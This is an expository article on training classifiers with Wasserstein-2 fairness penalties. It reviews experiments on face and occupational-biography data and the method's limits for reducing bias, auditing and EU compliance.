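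The pseudo-gradient may make this worse, because it can become very large where scores are sparse, as they are near 0.5 in a confident network. No run used the exact derivative, so the experiments don't separate this effect from that of a large lambda.

Risser and colleagues compared individual predictions from a plain network and one trained using the error penalty at lambda = 0.004. Of the six test faces whose scores changed most, three had scores that rose by 0.33 to 0.48, and three had scores that fell by 0.57 to 0.61. A fall that large always crosses the 0.5 threshold, so those last three faces went from "attractive" to "not attractive".

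The scores rose for people with glasses and relatively dark tans, and fell for women with very pale skin and no glasses. These features correlate with age in the data. Glasses are 4.71 times as frequent among older people as among young people, men are 2.01 times as frequent among older people, and pale skin is 1.8 times as frequent among the young. The changes are consistent with a network that compensates for age through visible features linked to it, but six extreme cases are weak evidence. Two plain networks trained from different starting points would also disagree strongly about some faces, and the paper gives no such comparison.

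### From two classes to 28 occupations

Jourdan and colleagues applied the method to the Bios dataset, which contains about 400,000 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. The classifier gives each occupation a score, with all 28 scores adding up to 1, and predicts the occupation with the highest score. Comparing men's and women's scores in all 28 dimensions at once would require far too many predictions at every update, because the number needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

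They avoided the problem by treating selected occupations one at a time. They first trained a network without the penalty and measured the gender gap for each occupation: the true positive rate for women minus that for men. A gap of −0.1 for surgeons, for example, means that the network recognizes 10 percentage points fewer of the female surgeons than of the male ones. They then retrained from the beginning with a penalty on the occupations where the gap was too large:

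$$R(\theta) + \sum_{c} \lambda_c\, W_2^2(\mu^c_{\theta,0}, \mu^c_{\theta,1}).$$

The sum runs over the selected occupations. For surgeons, $\mu^c_{\theta,0}$ and $\mu^c_{\theta,1}$ are the distributions of the "surgeon" score among surgeons of each gender. Each term is a one-dimensional distance, so the pseudo-gradient still applies. The simplification ignores relations between occupations. For example, if the network misclassifies female surgeons as nurses, the penalty can raise their "surgeon" score, but it doesn't act directly on their "nurse" score.

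The program applies an occupation's penalty term only when the mini-batch includes someone with that occupation. Each term uses 16 extra biographies per gender, so two occupations can add 64 predictions to a mini-batch of 32. This helps explain why the penalty nearly doubled the training time.

The classifier was RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had pre-trained on a large body of text. Jourdan and colleagues trained it further on the biographies for five epochs and repeated the procedure five times, with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They penalized "surgeon", where the gap favoured men, and "model", where it favoured women. Both gaps exceeded 0.1 in size. They used cross-validation to choose a lambda of 0.0001 for both occupations.

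They also tested a common alternative, which removes explicit signs of gender from the text. Deleting words would have disrupted the sentences, so they changed every first name to Camille and used pronouns of one gender in all the biographies. They found no statistically significant difference between the all-female and all-male versions, and reported the female one.

For surgeons, neutral text reduced the gap substantially and the penalty reduced it further. For models, neutral text had little effect, while the penalty cut the gap by almost half but still left it large. Across all methods and runs, the plotted values for models range from roughly 0.25 to 0.4, far above the 0.1 threshold used to select occupations for treatment. The values for surgeons range from roughly 0.06 to 0.16 in men's favour.

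Accuracy changed little, with all three methods scoring between about 0.85 and 0.86. The penalized network scored slightly below the plain one and clearly above the one trained on neutral text. Jourdan and colleagues also found that the penalized network's accuracy varied less from run to run, although five runs are too few to measure stability well.

A penalty on two occupations could shift the bias to others. To check for this, Jourdan and colleagues compared how often the network confused each pair of occupations for women and for men, averaged over the five runs. The differences generally shrank, and none grew markedly. The paper shows these results as coloured grids without numbers or significance tests, so the check can rule out only large side effects.

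The appendix shows large gaps in three other occupations: paralegal, DJ and dietitian. Jourdan and colleagues did not try to correct them because the training data contain fewer than 100 biographies each of female DJs, male dietitians and male paralegals. With so few examples, they argue, a penalized network would memorize individual biographies instead of learning features that generalize. These gaps did not grow, but the method did not correct them either, and doing so would require more data.

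Small samples also make it harder to measure bias. In the doctoral thesis *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, Jourdan analyzed the same biographies and reported that standard fairness measures are inconsistent, particularly on smaller datasets.

### Tests by other researchers

Non-exhaustive searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of these results and no comparison of the penalty with competing methods by an outside group. Risser and Loubes co-wrote both the original paper and the biographies study.

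The closest thing to a later test comes from Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues, including Loubes. They trained a one-layer network on simulated biased data, using the exact gradient instead of the pseudo-gradient. They minimized $(1-\alpha)R + \alpha W_2^2$, so $\alpha$ played the role of lambda, and bias fell as $\alpha$ increased. They also tested the version for equalized odds, which has a separate penalty for each true label. Adding noise to protect privacy barely changed the results. The experiment supports penalizing the distance, but it didn't test the pseudo-gradient, and simulated data are an easier test than faces or biographies.

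Other researchers still use Wasserstein penalties in different forms. For example, *findr* (2026), a model for credit decisions, penalizes the Wasserstein-1 distance between groups' scores, which it computes exactly by sorting.

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) applies a Wasserstein penalty to a network's internal representations of a text, and tests it on the biographies among other data. Risser and colleagues had suggested working on hidden layers to make training more stable. In the 2025 experiments, increasing the penalty's weight reduced the fairness gaps up to a point, after which they levelled off. On CelebA, by contrast, increasing lambda too far had made the results erratic. This gives the suggestion some support, but the networks, data and penalties all differ, so it doesn't establish that using hidden layers explains the greater stability.

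## Limits of the method as a remedy for bias

Better optimization might fix some weaknesses in the experiments, such as the unstable runs on CelebA. Other limits would remain even if training worked perfectly, because they come from what the penalty measures and from the data it needs.

### Small distances and unequal decisions

If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the squared Wasserstein distance is only 0.0004. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first group receives no positive predictions and disparate impact (DI) is 0. Groups can also have equal rates of positive predictions but very different scores. If half of group 0 scores 0.1 and half 0.51, while half of group 1 scores 0.49 and half 0.99, DI is 1 but the squared distance is about 0.19. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would then reduce DI to 0.

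How far the decisions can diverge depends on how tightly the scores crowd around the threshold. Assume that neither group's density of scores exceeds $M$, so an interval of width $h$ never contains more than a share $Mh$ of either group. If the rates of positive predictions differ by $\delta$, then a share $\delta$ of the matching quantiles lies on opposite sides of the threshold, and the two scores in each of these pairs are at least $\delta/M$ apart. Therefore

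$$W_2^2 \ge \frac{\delta^3}{M^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \le \left(M^2\, W_2^2\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $M = 2$, a squared distance of 0.0004 allows a difference of at most 12 percentage points. This bound does not apply to the first example because all members of each group share a single score, so no finite $M$ exists.

A small difference in rates can mean a low DI when positive predictions are rare. If 3% of men and 1% of women win a scholarship, the rates differ by two percentage points and DI is 0.33.

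Risser and colleagues cite earlier work by del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes on the relation between Wasserstein distances and DI. Risser and colleagues' automatic rule for lambda also offers some protection, since it monitors DI at the threshold in use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is another check, and *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several measures for comparing whole score distributions. It equals the largest difference in positive rates between groups at any threshold, so it is 1 in the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51. This makes it useful for an audit, but it is harder to train on because it depends on the scores around a single threshold.

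### Choosing an equality and paying for it

Someone has to decide which quantity should be equal, because the common measures conflict. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of the two groups with a positive label. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), so their rates of positive predictions differ by

$$(p_1 - p_0)(TPR - FPR).$$

If the shares of positive labels differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can also satisfy statistical parity only if TPR = FPR, which means that its predictions carry no information about the labels. A useful classifier therefore can't satisfy both criteria.

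For job recommendations, Jourdan and colleagues chose equal true positive rates. They call a system unfair if it recommends suitable men clearly more often than suitable women. Risser and colleagues offer both the prediction penalty and the error penalty and let the user choose.

Parity has a price when the groups really differ. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, calculated it for predictions of a quantity, with squared error as the loss. They start from the best possible predictor, which gives each person the average outcome among people with the same features and the same group. Making the predictions independent of the group adds at least a certain amount to the mean squared error: the average squared Wasserstein-2 distance from each group's best predictions to their barycenter. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine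 Learning* (2020), which Loubes co-wrote, applies the result to two groups. If they make up shares $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ of the population, the price simplifies to

$$\pi_0\,\pi_1\,W_2^2(\mu_0, \mu_1),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions of the best predictions in each group.

This is the prediction penalty multiplied by $\pi_0\pi_1$. When a network's scores match the true probabilities, the penalty is therefore proportional to the increase in mean squared error from removing the disparity completely. If the two groups of four people in the earlier example had such scores, full parity would add 0.045 / 4, or about 0.011, to the mean squared error.

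The best fair predictor takes a person's rank within their own group and averages the scores at that rank across all groups, weighted by group size. The smaller group's scores therefore move further. If it makes up 10% of the population, its scores move 90% of the way towards the majority's, while the majority's move 10% of the way towards the minority's. This predictor needs each person's group as an input. The penalized network usually predicts without it, so it may lose more accuracy at full parity.

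Le Gouic and colleagues note that their formula does not give the extra error of yes-or-no decisions, although it still helps in understanding the scores before a threshold is applied. The extra error can be larger for decisions. Suppose two groups of equal size have positive labels for 30% and 10% of their members, and the features predict these labels perfectly. The best fair predictor gives a score of 0.5 to the 20% of each group ranked just below the top 10%, whose labels are positive in the first group and negative in the second. This adds 0.05 to the mean squared error. If all these people receive the same decision, it is wrong for half of them, so accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

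The measured loss of accuracy is also correct only if the labels are correct. In the same example, suppose 30% of each group is qualified, but past employers rejected two thirds of the qualified people in the second group. A classifier that correctly identifies who is qualified would appear 90% accurate, because it disagrees with the labels of a fifth of that group. A classifier that copies the labels would appear perfectly accurate, even though it wrongly rejects those people.

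The digits experiment had correct test labels, so it could show a gain from ignoring bad labels. Real hiring records rarely have correct labels to compare against, so a fall in measured accuracy may mean that the classifier has become worse or that the correction is working. Whoever chooses the regularization weight lambda therefore has to find out how the labels arose.

Some newer transport methods make the trade-off easier to adjust. With the 2026 formula for counterfactually fair regression, a user can choose a compromise after training, whereas Wasserstein regularization requires retraining the network for each new value of lambda. However, the formula applies to regression, and it doesn't solve the problem of biased labels.

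### Levelling down

Two groups can become more equal because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group deteriorates, and the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks either way. Philosophers and lawyers call the second outcome levelling down, and many of them object to it.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme version on CelebA. They tested existing fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and regularization, with gender as the sensitive variable and 13 labels to predict. On average over the labels, every method lowered accuracy for both groups. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more in the group where it had been higher.

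They explain that modern image networks can fit their training labels almost perfectly. Error rates on the training data are then close to zero in both groups, so constraining those rates has almost no effect. The gap appears on new images and depends on how well the network generalizes to each group. A constraint can still narrow the gap by making the network less accurate, since even a random classifier satisfies equalized odds.

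Zietlow and colleagues do not include the Wasserstein-2 penalty in their list of methods. Their argument applies most directly to the error penalty, which has little difference to reduce once the errors in both groups are close to zero. This is less of a problem for the prediction penalty. In CelebA, young people are labeled "attractive" more often, so a network that memorizes every label still has different score distributions for young and older people. Zietlow and colleagues limit their analysis to measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, and say that it may be possible to enforce statistical parity without held-out data.

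Their own remedy creates more training images for the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data. A generative network makes these images by blending a photograph with similar ones that have the same label. With 160,000 training images and four groups defined by gender and label, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22 to 12 percentage points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.8%.

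With only two groups and 10,000 images, the same remedy raised accuracy in the worst group from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in true positive rates grew from 23 to 25 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would have rejected this improvement. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-performing group and collecting more data for that group.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to the usual practice of maximizing accuracy while enforcing equality. Most group measures don't specify which people should receive the positive decisions, and making the better-off group worse off is often the way to satisfy them with the least loss of accuracy. The paper allows for two broad exceptions, in which the search for a model may fail or the model may not be flexible enough to treat the groups differently. The second exception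 is unlikely to protect users of large image networks, because a network that can recognize age in a face can treat young and older people differently even if age is not an input.

Risser and colleagues reported results for each group, so readers can check for levelling down. The results on the Adult dataset were mixed, since true positive rates rose for both men and women, but nearly all of the lost accuracy was among women.

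### Who is compared with whom

A classifier can also treat groups equally while treating individuals arbitrarily. Suppose half of the men and half of the women applying to a company are engineers, and the rest are musicians. A classifier gives male engineers and female musicians a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. The two groups have identical score distributions, so the penalty is zero and DI is 1, yet the classifier rejects every female engineer.

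Kim and colleagues proved that every perfectly group-fair model implicitly matches members of one group with members of the other who receive the same score. In the example, the model matches male engineers with female musicians. The Wasserstein-2 penalty can't prevent this, because it pairs people by the rank of their scores, regardless of their qualifications.

*Fairness Through Matching* reverses the procedure. The user chooses the matching before training, and the program penalizes the average difference between the scores of matched people. Kim and colleagues showed that any matching can produce a group-fair model this way, so group fairness alone is no reason to prefer a sensible matching to an absurd one.

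Of the two recommended ways to match people, one pairs those whose features are as similar as possible, which improves fairness within subsets of the population. The other also takes the output into account, which gives better predictions and comes closer to equalized odds. Neither is designed to achieve the best possible trade-off between group fairness and accuracy, and the user still has to decide which features make two people similar. If a career break counts as a relevant difference, for example, the matching may preserve a disadvantage that the user wanted to remove.

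A simpler remedy is to compare people only within relevant subgroups. Jourdan and colleagues compared female surgeons with male surgeons, and the 2025 work on private Wasserstein gradients used a separate penalty for each true label. A penalty within each profession would have detected the rejections of engineers. But each subdivision leaves fewer people for estimating the distributions.

### Training needs to know the groups

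The penalty works only if the training data include the sensitive variable. Grari and Detyniecki (2022) note in *Fairness without the Sensitive Attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* that companies often don't collect it, partly because of privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They use a network that infers hidden variables from the observed ones.

Inferred groups are an imperfect substitute for the real ones. If the groups are the same size and the inference is right for 80% of the people in each, a real difference of 20 percentage points in positive rates appears as only 12, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to the scores. In that case, making the inferred groups' scores more alike would still make the real groups' scores more alike. But an inference based on stereotypes makes more mistakes about untypical people, who may also receive untypical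 scores, and then equality between the inferred groups guarantees little about the real ones. The 2025 work on fair text classification instead transfers knowledge about the sensitive variable from a different dataset.

The variable must also have exactly two values. The formula from Le Gouic and colleagues covers any number of groups, as does a penalty that Chiappa and colleagues had already proposed. Jourdan and colleagues extended the neural network method to more occupations but still compared only two genders.

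Treating two variables separately doesn't prevent bias against particular combinations of them. Suppose a classifier accepts all young men and older women, and rejects all young women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have equal acceptance rates, and so do young and older people, even though every young woman is rejected. Comparing all four groups would reveal this. But the number of groups doubles with each additional two-valued variable, and ten variables would divide the 45,222 people in the Adult data into 1,024 groups averaging 44 people. Jourdan and colleagues considered fewer than 100 biographies too few for reliable treatment.

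In images, the variable behind a bias may be one that nobody has thought of. Risser, Picard, Hervier and Loubes addressed this problem in *Detecting and Processing Unsuspected Sensitive Variables for Robust Machine Learning* (2023), which separates methods for detecting suspected causes of bias from methods for detecting unsuspected ones. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) covers ways of revealing bias before ways of reducing it, and ends with an industrial example from remote sensing. Once someone has identified the variable and labelled the training images with it, the penalty can treat it like gender or age.

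European law makes some of these labels easier to use than others. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data under the GDPR, which organizations may process only under narrow conditions. Gender and age, the sensitive variables in the census, face and biography experiments, are not special categories. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Training with the penalty could fit this exception, but the duty to delete makes it harder to retrain the network or check it again later.

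### Mitigation, auditing and certification

Loubes and his co-authors on the biographies study present the method as preparation for certification. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act listed job recommendation as a high-risk use, and it remained on the list in the adopted law. Jourdan and colleagues expected that providers would have to show that their systems have suitable statistical properties and tell users where predictions may be unreliable or biased. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

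Jourdan and colleagues argue that their strategy makes it possible to certify unbiased decisions for classes that ordinary training would treat unfairly, as long as the training data are representative and varied enough. They say a company would have to collect more data for poorly represented classes. The claim about certification is too strong, because the penalty reduces a gap but does not guarantee that it falls to any particular level. In their own experiment, the gap for the occupation "model" remained far above 0.1, the threshold that had led them to treat that occupation. Certification would require measuring the finished network.

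Such measurements also need a lot of data. If an auditor tests 100 women and 100 men in one occupation, and the network recognizes 70% of each, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 13 percentage points, which is wider than the 10-point threshold. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 650 people of each gender.

The audit should also use measures other than the one used in training, such as disparate impact (DI) and equalized odds. A network trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance between groups will tend to score well on that distance, even if its decisions at the threshold are still unequal.
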